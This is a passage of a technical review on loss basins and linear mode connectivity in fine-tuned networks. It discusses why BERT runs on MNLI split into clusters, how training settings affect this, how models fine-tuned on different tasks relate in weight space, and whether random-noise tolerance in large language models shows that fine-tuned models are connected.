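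Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a text-generating language model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They started from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining, and later checkpoints again gave higher barriers. Each of these fine-tuning results is an average of only two runs, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size.

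The final distance between the copies rose with the barrier on CIFAR but hardly at all for BERT. The paper's main text extends the BERT result to fine-tuned language models in general, but its appendix reports a clearer correlation for OLMo and a weak or absent one for vision transformers, so the difference is not simply between image and language models.

The RoBERTa models had similar barriers on MNLI but formed no clear clusters. They also relied less on word overlap than the BERT models did. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's split may come from too little pretraining. But RoBERTa was also pretrained with a slightly different objective and other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining length.

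The MultiBERT experiment isolates the effect of pretraining length, since all the checkpoints come from one run. But Kwok and colleagues only measured barriers between pairs of copies in that experiment, and did not look for clusters or test for shortcuts. Together, the two experiments show that longer pretraining does not reliably remove barriers. They do not show whether it removes the division into two groups, because barriers of similar height can occur with or without clusters.

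More pretraining may also change which rule a model tends to follow without changing how well runs are connected. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested RoBERTa models by fine-tuning them on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models tended to follow the grammatical rule only if they had been pretrained on abundant data. This could explain why RoBERTa scores better than BERT on word overlap, even if its barriers are no lower.

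### Learning rate and training length

Fine-tuned image networks can also leave the basin they first reached. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet either with labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). They searched for the learning rate and training length that gave the best single network. Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with those settings had no significant barrier between them, measured as a drop in accuracy.

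The fine-tuned network then went through four more training cycles, each starting at a high learning rate that gradually fell. With moderate settings, the final network was still connected to the first fine-tuned network, but a zone of low accuracy appeared between them when the rate was higher and the cycles were longer.

The table gives the peak learning rate and number of passes through the data for three of their experiments. The best results came from cycles that stayed in the basin, while the most aggressive cycles left it.

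| Pretraining and new task | First fine-tuning | Best later cycles | Most aggressive later cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 0.025, 51 passes | 0.05, about 13 passes | 0.05, 102 passes |
| Supervised, SUN-397 (scenes) | 0.0005, 256 passes | 0.016, 32 passes | 0.016, 256 passes |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 0.05, 25 passes | 0.1, about 12 passes | 0.2, 100 passes |

On CIFAR-10 and SUN-397, the best and the most aggressive cycles had the same peak learning rate and differed only in length, by a factor of eight. So the learning rate alone does not determine whether a network leaves the basin; that seems to depend on how far the rate and the length together let it travel. In a variation that supports this, the researchers started every extra cycle from the first fine-tuned network instead of from the end of the previous cycle, and networks trained with the same aggressive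 settings stayed much better connected to that first network.

On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell with each cycle while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. Test accuracy fell most steeply for the networks that left the basin, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that these networks overfitted the new task and lost the advantages of transfer learning.

However, test accuracy also fell in cycles that stayed in the basin, so crossing a barrier was not the only cause. Long training at a high learning rate could both move a network out of the basin and erode what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers leave open whether a network must stay in the basin to benefit from transfer, or whether their method merely explores the surrounding area poorly. The single outlier among the CoLA models suggests that a different basin need not be worse.

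These results extend Wortsman and colleagues' finding that a tenfold higher learning rate produced a barrier between CLIP models. They don't directly explain the split in BERT, which occurred at the recommended rate of 0.00002 after only three passes. But learning rates can't be compared directly across networks and training methods, and that rate may be high relative to BERT's loss landscape on MNLI.

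Other training settings have a less certain effect. In ResNet-20 trained from scratch, Kwok and colleagues found lower barriers when they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start or used a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the first step. The main text and appendix of their paper report opposite effects for batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), so the paper does not support a reliable rule for either setting.

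They also found that training was less stable with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, than with plain SGD. But the choice of optimizer can't fully explain the contrast between text and images. The BERT models used a version of Adam, and Mrabah and colleagues used SGD for the CLIP runs that stayed together, but Wortsman and colleagues also used a version of Adam for their CLIP models, most of which averaged well.

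### Training the output layer first

A new output layer usually starts with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show why this disturbs the pretrained network beneath it. In their simplified model, a matrix B turns the input x into features Bx, and the output layer v turns these into a prediction v·Bx. If the right answer is y and the loss is the squared error, one training step with learning rate η changes B by

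2η·(y − v·Bx)·v·xᵀ.

The change in the features is proportional to the error and points in the direction of v. When the output layer is untrained, the error is usually large and v is random, so the first steps move the features in a random direction. If v is (1, 0) in one run and (0, 1) in another, training on the same example changes only the first feature in one run and only the second in the other. Two runs can therefore start to diverge at the first step.

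The remedy is to train only the output layer first, with the pretrained network frozen, and then train everything. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, this changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The first stage is also a convex problem, because with the rest of the network frozen, the output scores are linear in the output layer's weights and cross-entropy is convex in the scores. The loss therefore has no separate valleys, and with enough training every run approaches the same lowest loss, whatever its random start or data order. All runs should then enter the second stage with similar output layers on top of identical pretrained weights.

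Juneja and colleagues tried this with BERT on MNLI. The convexity gaps became much smaller and the two strong clusters disappeared, although one model remained a slight outlier. Scores on the lexical overlap part of HANS changed only slightly, so most of the variation in behaviour remained. This fits the earlier estimate that cluster membership accounts for less than a third of the variance in those scores.

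The experiment changes two things at once. It gives all runs nearly the same output layer, and it gives them a trained one, which disturbs the features less. Other experiments suggest that sharing the layer is not enough to keep runs in the same basin. The CoLA models all started with the same untrained output layer, yet one of the 48 landed in a different basin. Kwok and colleagues used the same seed for both copies of each BERT model and still found barriers.

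The trained output layer may therefore matter more. Khan and colleagues' ModernBERT runs, which all started from the same trained output layers, also had almost no drop in accuracy between them. But no experiment here separates the two effects on MNLI. One way to separate them would be to fine-tune many models from a single untrained output layer, changing only the data order, and see whether the two clusters return.

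Across ten image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that training the output layer first also improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning, by about 1 percentage point on data like the training data and 10 points on out-of-distribution data. Juneja and colleagues suggest that it may do better partly because it avoids certain basins. That is possible, but Kumar and colleagues explain the gain without basins. In their account, ordinary fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data but leaves those of other inputs largely unchanged. The output layer is fitted to the changed features, so it works badly on the other inputs.

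### When does a run commit to a basin?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether longer training would move models from the smaller cluster into the larger one, as it might if runs chose their basin late. They measured the convexity gaps between their 100 QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster tended to drift towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap a run, and that one could detect early in training which heuristic a model will follow.

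Most runs in the experiment did not switch clusters, but the evidence that they were trapped is weaker. After a short initial rise, the learning rate fell steadily, so late in training a model would have moved little even where the loss was flat. A stronger test would keep the learning rate constant for longer, or raise it again, and count how many central models left their cluster. Because runs drifted towards the larger cluster, the cluster sizes also depend partly on when training stops.

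The prediction about heuristics needs particular caution because it was tested on QQP, where the two clusters barely differed on the diagnostic set of reordered questions. Knowing early which cluster a QQP model will join therefore doesn't establish which rule it will follow. The paper reports no such tracking over time for MNLI, where the clusters differ more in behaviour.

Kwok and colleagues found that changes made earlier in fine-tuning led to higher barriers in every BERT checkpoint they tested, which fits the view that the early part of fine-tuning matters most. The effect of training the output layer first also fits this view, since doing so removes a large source of difference from the first steps. Frankle and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks trained from scratch, where copies made after an early period of training stayed connected.

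A run may also stay in one region of weight space without a loss barrier around it. Di Carlo and colleagues copied ResNet-110 networks at different points in training on CIFAR-100, then measured loss and curvature along the line between the copies at the end of training. The loss varied more than the curvature when the copies were made early, but the curvature varied more when they were made later. Curvature can therefore still rise between two networks after the loss barrier has nearly disappeared, and SGD noise tends to push networks away from regions of high curvature. If this also happens in BERT, the lack of a barrier would not mean that runs can move freely between two regions. However, the ResNets started from random weights, and nobody has reported the same measurements for the BERT clusters.

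### Do easily read features steer the choice?

Timing explains when runs split, but not why BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI end up with these particular rules. One possible explanation is how easily fine-tuning can use each feature of the pretrained network. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) note that a simple classifier can tell who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's internal representations, with over 90% accuracy. Yet BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI often rely on shared words instead.

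They hypothesize that the feature a model uses depends on how easily a classifier can extract each feature after pretraining and on how much of the fine-tuning data contradicts the shortcut. They measure extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on the labels received so far. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, later labels take few bits and the total is low.

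They first tested the idea on a small network without pretraining. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the true rule was whether it contained a 1, which took about 290 bits, the network learned the rule perfectly once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. When the true rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about 398,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

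They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 on 20 datasets of generated sentences, each with a true grammatical rule and a shortcut such as sentence length. The correlations between the feature the models used and both extractability and contradicting evidence were again statistically significant. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

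One weakness is that Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training all of a network's weights, which is close to measuring how quickly fine-tuning learns a feature. It is therefore less surprising that their measure predicts what fine-tuning learns.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoided this problem by reading the features from a frozen network. They took facts that a language model already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Places in Europe were labelled "crab", for example, and places in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places and tested whether it labelled the rest correctly. They did the same for 70 relations in 11 models.

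Across relations, success correlated strongly (between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model) with how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Three repetitions in one model, with new seeds and labels, gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

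This is strong evidence that a checkpoint's features influence what fine-tuning learns, but it doesn't explain why runs from the same checkpoint split. All the BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI started with the same features, equally easy to extract, so the split must come from something that differs between the runs, such as the data order or the output layer.

The two ideas fit together if ease of extraction determines how evenly matched the possible rules are. When one rule has a clear advantage, every run should learn it, whatever its seed. When two rules are about evenly matched, small early differences could determine which one a run learns. That would match Yang and Park's finding that the fine-tuning seed mattered mainly for borderline checkpoints.

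It would also help explain the effect of training the output layer first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes classifiers trained on another network's internal representations. When an easy and a hard feature predicted the label equally well, biases in those representations affected which feature the classifier relied on. An output layer trained on frozen BERT would likewise pick up BERT's biases before the rest of the network began to change. Every run would then start with the same bias, instead of one that depended on random weights.

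Networks also sometimes favour an easier feature over one that predicts the label better, as *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports. On MNLI, word overlap is plausibly one of these easier features, since it is simple to detect and few training examples contradict it.

Juneja and colleagues mention feature availability only as a possible influence on basins, and neither Lovering and colleagues nor Mehri and Schütze measured loss barriers. Juneja and colleagues also suggest that image classifiers may split less because they can combine local textures and curves, whereas understanding a sentence requires a structure that covers all of it. One could test the role of features directly by measuring how easily a classifier reads word overlap and sentence structure from each MultiBERT checkpoint, then fine-tuning a hundred models from each on MNLI. If features matter, two clusters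 should appear mainly where the two features are about equally easy to read.

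## Do models fine-tuned on different tasks share a region of weights?

When two models are fine-tuned on different tasks from the same checkpoint, the straight line between their weights usually doesn't pass through a region of high loss. Models partway along this line often perform better on average across several tasks than either fine-tuned model, but a model fine-tuned for a particular task is usually still the best at it.

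Two runs on the same task minimize the same loss, so that is the loss to measure at points between their weights. Models fine-tuned on different tasks minimize different losses, and weights that are good for one task may be bad for the other. The experimenter then has to choose whether to measure the loss on one of the two tasks, the average of both losses, or the loss on a third task that neither model was trained on.

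The output layers are another difficulty. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another has three outputs, while a model that judges sentiment may have two, so their output layers cannot be averaged. Researchers have avoided this by choosing datasets with the same classes, by training a new output layer for every model on the line, or by comparing the models' internal signals instead of their losses.

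It also helps to separate two claims: that the region between the models is connected, and that its interior is good at every task. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on its own task and 1.2 on model B's task, and the reverse is true of model B. On each task, the baseline at the midpoint of the line is 0.7. Three possible results are:

| Midpoint's loss on each task | Rise above the baseline | Result |
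|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | a barrier between the models |
| 0.7 | 0 | no barrier, but mediocre at both tasks |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | no barrier, and nearly as good as each model at its own task |

In the last row, the midpoint beats both models on the average of the two tasks (0.3 against 0.7), but each model is better at its own task. So a good average doesn't show that the midpoint is as good as a fine-tuned model at that model's task.

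### Photographs, clip art and drawings

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the case where the tasks differ least. The parts of DomainNet contain different styles of image but have the same 345 classes, so each output stands for the same class in every network. They could therefore average the weights of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs with those of one fine-tuned on drawings, including the output layer, and test the result on any of the styles.

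The paper reports five combinations of training and test styles. In three, one of the two networks had trained on the test style. In the other two, neither network had. One of these used clip art to test a network trained on photographs and another trained on drawings, and the other used photographs to test a network trained on clip art and another trained on drawings. Accuracy rose rather than fell in the middle of the line between the fine-tuned networks' weights. Fine-tuned networks also did better on unfamiliar styles than networks trained from random weights. In six further tests, one network had trained on two styles at once, but the paper draws no separate conclusion from these.

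Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that all the fine-tuned networks are in one shared basin, whatever style of picture they were trained on. The rise in accuracy is good evidence that no ridge separates them, but their own definition of a basin also requires the loss to be nearly constant inside it. On photographs, a network trained on clip art presumably makes many more mistakes than one trained on photographs, so the error would vary too much along the line between the two. The experiment also changes only the style of the pictures, not the task, and it could not include the chest X-rays because they have no classes in common with DomainNet.

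### A gradual exchange between text tasks

Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on T5, which writes its answers as text and so doesn't need a new output layer for each dataset. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and another on ANLI, a dataset for the same task with examples designed to fool models. They fine-tuned two more copies to judge sentiment, one on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and the other on Yelp reviews.

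Along the line from the MNLI model to the ANLI model, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily while accuracy on ANLI rose. Performance was never much lower than at both ends, so the models are connected.

The researchers checked which training examples the interpolated models classified correctly at four evenly spaced points between the two ends. They rated each example's difficulty by the probability that the model assigned to the right answer during fine-tuning, and by how much that probability varied. As the interpolated models moved away from the MNLI model, they lost the hard MNLI examples first and then the easy ones, and they seldom regained an example they had lost. As they approached the ANLI model, they gained the easy ANLI examples before the hard ones. This helps explain why the exchange is gradual, since each step mainly affects examples of a certain difficulty.

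The results looked different for MNLI, an inference task, and SST-2, a sentiment task. Each model scored near chance on the other's task, about 33% on MNLI and 50% on SST-2, and Qin and colleagues call such models "disconnected". But near-chance scores don't show that a loss barrier separates the models. A model trained only on sentiment hasn't been trained on which answer means "contradicts", so it can fail at MNLI even if its internal signals contain the information it needs.

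They also varied the amount of pretraining, using checkpoints from a RoBERTa model that they trained from scratch. With more pretraining, models did well on both MNLI and SST-2 along a wider stretch of the line. After 60,000 steps, they found no stretch where performance was poor on both tasks. Models fine-tuned on MNLI alone needed much less pretraining to become connected, with no drop in performance between them at checkpoints after 6,250 steps. So pretraining seems to connect models fine-tuned on the same task well before it removes the stretch of poor performance between models fine-tuned on different tasks.

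This may be compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding that more pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. If the batch size stayed the same throughout, 60,000 steps covered only about half as many examples as BERT's original pretraining. The least stable checkpoints in their experiments came much later in pretraining.

### Regions for datasets and tasks

The largest study of the question is by Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36 English classification datasets, with several seeds for each, and first asked whether similar data led to similar weights. For each model, they subtracted the pretrained weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights θ to get the displacement τ = θ − θ₀. They compared two models by the cosine of the angle between their displacements,

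cos(τ₁, τ₂) = τ₁·τ₂ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖),

which is 1 if the models moved in the same direction and 0 if they moved at right angles.

Spectral clustering on these similarities, with 20 seeds per dataset and 12 clusters, put 98% of the models in the cluster for their own dataset. With three clusters, it grouped 90% of the models with others for the same kind of task (inference between sentences, sentiment or topic). Models trained on 200 to 3,000 examples from one of nine datasets still clustered by dataset rather than by the amount of data, so a few hundred examples were enough to set the direction in which the weights moved. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* also reports that fine-tuned weights contain information about the fine-tuning data.

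The clusters group models by direction, not by the loss between them, so they are not basins. Straight-line distance gave no clear clusters, possibly because weights also grow during training for reasons unrelated to the data. The source of the text mattered less than the task, as models trained on Twitter posts were hard to separate from the others. When the researchers fine-tuned two separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa, the models clustered by pretrained checkpoint regardless of their fine-tuning data, so each checkpoint has its own set of regions.

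To compare models trained for different tasks, Gueta and colleagues used what they call the generalized loss. They discard a model's output layer, freeze the remaining weights ω, and train a new output layer φ on the dataset of interest:

φ* = the φ that minimizes loss(φ, ω) on the training data,

generalized loss(ω) = loss(φ*, ω) on the test data.

Training the output layer is a convex problem, so repeated runs give similar results. With an output layer trained on MNLI, a sentiment model can have a meaningful loss on that task, which avoids the near-chance scores that Qin and colleagues found.

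The researchers measured this loss along lines between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, the same task and different tasks. For the broadest comparison, they drew 25 lines, joining each of five MNLI models to each of five SST-2 models, and averaged the loss over a general collection of 12 datasets. On average, models along the lines had a lower loss than those at the ends.

The generalized loss is a more lenient test than ordinary interpolation because every model on the line gets an output layer fitted to its own internal signals. The new layer can partly compensate if two models use those signals in incompatible ways. This may explain why Gueta and colleagues found no barrier on the ten lines between five RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, whereas Juneja and colleagues found barriers about as high as BERT's for RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the same task. The training settings may also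 have differed. Gueta and colleagues also averaged their results over all the lines, which could hide a barrier on one or two of them.

### Inside and outside the region

Lines cover very little of a region, so Gueta and colleagues also took random weighted averages of all the models in a group. They compared three kinds of model: the fine-tuned models in the group, the random averages of them ("interior models"), and outside models. At the first two levels, the outside models were ones fine-tuned on other datasets. At the general level, they were copies of the pretrained model moved in a random direction, by as much as fine-tuning typically moves a model. The table shows how often a model of one kind had a loss at least as low as one of another kind:

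| Group of fine-tuned models | Loss measured on | Fine-tuned beats outside | Interior beats outside | Interior beats fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Sentence-inference datasets | the inference datasets | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| General collection | the whole collection | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

Interior models won most comparisons at every level, but the samples are small. With five fine-tuned models and five interior ones on MNLI, 88% means 22 of 25 comparisons. Random averages of several models also tend to lie near the middle of the group, so these comparisons test the centre better than the areas near the edge.

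The researchers looked for the edge of the region by extending the lines past the fine-tuned models, and the loss rose quickly. They describe the region as fairly flat with steep sides, with the fine-tuned models near its boundary. This matches what Neyshabur and colleagues found for pairs of image networks trained on the same data.

The researchers also started at the centre of the MNLI group and moved the weights in random directions. The resulting models did as well on MNLI as the fine-tuned ones, provided they were no further from the centre than the fine-tuned ones were. Good performance therefore doesn't depend on moving in the directions in which the fine-tuned models differ from each other, and the region of good models extends beyond their averages. Moving towards the origin, which shrinks all the weights together, did not reduce performance even at greater distances, and the researchers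 have no explanation for this.

### Is the interior good at every task?

The results for several tasks are averages, so an interior model can have the best average score without being the best at any one task. Gueta and colleagues checked this by testing models on one dataset of the general collection at a time. On each dataset, the model fine-tuned on it performed best, followed by models near the centre of the group, then models fine-tuned on a different dataset.

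Baumann and colleagues found a similar compromise when they trained a small GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text in turn. After training on one kind, they moved the model only part of the way from its old weights to its new ones. This often gave better average results across all ten kinds than moving the whole way, especially after long stretches of training, but the model adapted less to the most recent kind. However, they interpolated between a model and its own later version, not between two models fine-tuned separately.

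The centre may also be a better starting point for further training than the pretrained checkpoint. Gueta and colleagues averaged the models for the general collection, leaving out those trained on the target dataset, and then fine-tuned the result on the target using BitFit, a method that trains only a small subset of the weights. Average accuracy over 12 datasets was 65.5%, compared with 61.5% from the pretrained weights. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as 3.06 points, but its table of results gives 4.03, which is what the individual scores imply.)

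Most of the gain came from a few datasets, with the largest improvements on RTE (11.2 points), MNLI (9.9) and QNLI (8.9). All three tasks involve inference between sentences, and for each one, the average still included models trained on the other two. On BoolQ, CoLA and MultiRC, accuracy changed by less than half a point, and on WNLI it fell by 1.4. The advantage may come mostly from training on related tasks, rather than from a region that is good for language in general. The comparison is also limited to light fine-tuning. The pretrained model reached only 53% on MNLI with BitFit, while Juneja and colleagues' fully fine-tuned BERT models scored about 84%.

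### Cross-task linearity

A different approach is to ignore the losses and compare the signals inside the networks. Zhou and colleagues say that two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, fine-tuned on different datasets, satisfy cross-task linearity if

f⁽ˡ⁾(α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂) ≈ α·f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1 − α)·f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

for every layer l, every α between 0 and 1, and inputs from both datasets. Here f⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of numbers that layer l produces for an input. In other words, averaging the weights of the two models gives nearly the same signals as running both models and averaging their signals.

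The two sides of the equation are lists of numbers that could point in the same direction but differ in size, so the researchers tested both direction and size. For direction, they measured the cosine between the two sides, which should be close to 1. For size, they projected the left side onto the right and divided the projection's length by the length of the right side. This ratio should also be close to 1. An earlier property, layerwise linear feature connectivity, requires only that the two sides be proportional.

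Both conditions held approximately for ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned on different CIFAR-100 classes, and for copies of a handwritten-digit network fine-tuned on digits rotated by different angles. The researchers checked that the two fine-tuned networks' signals clearly differed, because otherwise the match would be trivial.

Zhou and colleagues stress that linear mode connectivity can fail for these models even when the signals match. They define it as a nearly constant loss along the line, but models trained for different tasks don't have equal losses on either task. If the equation held exactly at the output, there would still be no barrier above the weighted baseline on either task, for the same reason as in an exactly linear network.

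But even if outputs changed exactly linearly between the two models' weights, that would not guarantee that the models in between are good at both tasks. Suppose an image belongs to the first of two classes, and the model fine-tuned for this task gives the classes scores of 4 and 0. If the other model gives 0 and 2, the midpoint's scores are 2 and 1, and its answer is still right. If the other model gives 0 and 6, the midpoint's scores are 2 and 3, and its answer is wrong. The midpoint does well at both tasks only if each model rarely overrides the other's correct answers on the other's task.

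This condition seems to hold for some image tasks. Zhou and colleagues took a pretrained vision transformer and replaced its signals at the ninth block with the average of the signals from two models edited for different tasks, leaving the later blocks with their pretrained weights. The combined network did well on both tasks, but when they used signals from only one of the edited models, it did well on only one task. This is direct evidence that averaged signals can keep information for both tasks.

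Extending these results from pairs to a whole region requires a further assumption. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that cross-task linearity is transitive, meaning that if it holds between models 1 and 2 and between models 2 and 3, it also holds between 1 and 3. They use this conjecture to extend cross-task linearity to mixtures of any number of models. Their pairs fit the conjecture, but they have not proved it. Straight low-loss connections are not transitive in general, as Garipov and colleagues' paths with one bend show.

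Later work sometimes treats the question as settled. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states as a theorem that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, possibly on different tasks, stay in the same basin, and credits the theorem to Neyshabur and colleagues. Their result is an observation about ResNet-50 networks, not a proof. The 2026 paper then derives linear mode connectivity from the theorem by assuming the basin is approximately convex, which is much of what the original experiments were meant to show.

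## Does the one-basin picture hold for large language models?

Most of the few pairs of large language models tested so far stayed connected after ordinary fine-tuning. But after further training on the scale of pretraining, performance can drop severely between the new weights and the checkpoint they started from. Most of these tests measured accuracy rather than loss, and none included enough runs to reveal a split like BERT's.

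### An observation restated as a theorem

Developers now routinely merge fine-tuned language models, and the usual explanation for why this works is that the models share a basin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* says that such models "tend to" share one, which allows for exceptions. But the theorem in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, from January 2026, covers fine-tuning on any task with any training settings, and the paper concludes from it that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint have linear mode connectivity.

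That step depends on the paper's assumption that the basin is "approximately convex". Without that assumption, the straight line between two models could leave the basin, because a connected region of low loss can bend, like the paths that Garipov and colleagues found.

The barriers between some fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models also contradict the paper's conclusion. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), a paper on multimodal models, cites the BERT result and concludes instead that a shared checkpoint doesn't guarantee a shared basin. It checks the loss at 11 points on the line between each pair of models.

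The experiments in *System 1&2 Synergy* had a practical aim. The researchers wanted to blend a model that answers directly with one that first reasons at length, to get accurate answers with less text. They used two pairs of models. One was the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. The table shows the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

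| Share of the reasoning model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B pair: accuracy | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B pair: answers with marked reasoning | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B pair: accuracy | 34.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| 7B pair: answers with marked reasoning | 0% | 0% | 18% | 79% | 100% |

Average accuracy never fell more than 0.3 points below the weighted average of the two endpoint models, which is good evidence against a broad drop between these models. The way the interpolated models answered changed much more abruptly. In the Qwen3-4B pair, marked reasoning was absent at a share of 0.3 and present in every answer at 0.7.

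The averages hide one exception, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. There the midpoint of the 7B pair scored 20%, while the two ends scored 20% and 43%. The midpoint was about 12 points below the average of the ends, a difference of only three or four problems. Such a dip would not count as a barrier under the paper's definition, which requires the loss to rise above that of the worse end rather than above the weighted average.

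The researchers did not report the loss along the line between the two models. They cite as evidence of connectivity a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the models' weights in every layer. But two sets of weights of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length, whereas the CLIP models of Mrabah and colleagues had moved by at most 0.012%. A high cosine shows that most of the weights' size still comes from the shared checkpoint, but it does not measure the loss between the two models.

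### How much random noise a model tolerates

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" differently, to mean the range of random changes to the weights that leaves a model's test scores intact. They studied chat models with seven to eight billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each test, they formed a random direction δ by drawing a separate number for each weight from a standard normal distribution. They then scored the model after changing its weights from θ to θ + αδ, so α is the typical change to a single weight. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests.

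Scores stayed almost constant up to a threshold and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the knowledge and mathematics scores did not change at all up to α = 0.0015. The coding score held up less well:

| Noise α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The flat region grew with model size. A Qwen model with 0.5B weights had no clear flat region, while the region for a 32B model was nearly twice as wide as for the 7B model.

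Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, but a handful of directions can't represent a space with billions of dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled 100,000 random directions and counted each as a success if the score stayed exactly the same. They used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a confidence interval for the true success rate. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal benchmark, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are flat at σ = 0.01, where σ is the typical change to one weight. About 90,250 successes would be enough for this conclusion.

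This bound covers one model and one benchmark, and its scale is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The paper describes the refusal score as constant only up to 0.001, and the coding score had already fallen to zero at 0.006. The bound is therefore stronger evidence that most random directions look alike than that the flat region has any particular width.

The flat floor also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the likelihood of the answers instead, the landscape was smooth. In a small GPT-2 model they trained themselves, cross-entropy rose from 3.05 without noise to 3.13 at α = 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02 and 6.08 at 0.03.

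Noise can change a model's confidence without changing its answers, which partly explains the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that there is more to it, because models on the flat floor often word their solutions differently and still reach the right result. Even so, a constant score does not rule out a rise in loss.

### Why noise tolerance does not show connectivity

A fine-tuning update is not a random direction. Random noise spreads its movement over all dimensions, so it moves the model very little along any one of them. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 as the basin size of Qwen2.5-7B. Over seven billion weights, noise of this size moves the model a total distance of

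0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251.

Along any single direction chosen in advance, the noise typically moves the model only 0.003. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with sample responses, moved the model only 3.14 in total, but all of that was along one line, so the update went about a thousand times as far in its own direction as the noise did.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction of the update and is flat in all others. The noise raises the loss by ½ × 0.003² = 0.0000045 on average, which is too little to notice. A step of 3.14 in that direction raises it by ½ × 3.14² ≈ 4.9. Noise can likewise miss a ridge between two fine-tuned models, because very little of the noise lies along the line between them. The statistical bound doesn't rule this out, since the directions that join fine-tuned models are a tiny share of all directions and could all be among those that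 are not flat.

Chen and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning directions can differ from random ones. The line from Qwen2.5-7B to an official version fine-tuned on similar data looked much like a random direction, but in the Alpaca direction the flat region was narrower and its edge sharper. In a few directions, even a small step ruins every score.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a similar contrast after reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of worked examples. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On tests unrelated to the training, moving the weights in the GRPO direction damaged performance more than moving them equally far in a random direction.

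Chen and colleagues nevertheless compare the lengths of fine-tuning updates with 251 and conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. But a model could still lose its abilities after moving less than 251 in a sensitive direction, and a longer move can be harmless. They measured a distance of 359 between DeepSeek's reasoning model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet *System 1&2 Synergy* reports that average accuracy stayed high for weights between the two.

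They also prove a guarantee that holds in every direction. If the weights move by a distance D, the model's score averaged over the noise falls by at most

D / (√(2π) · σ).

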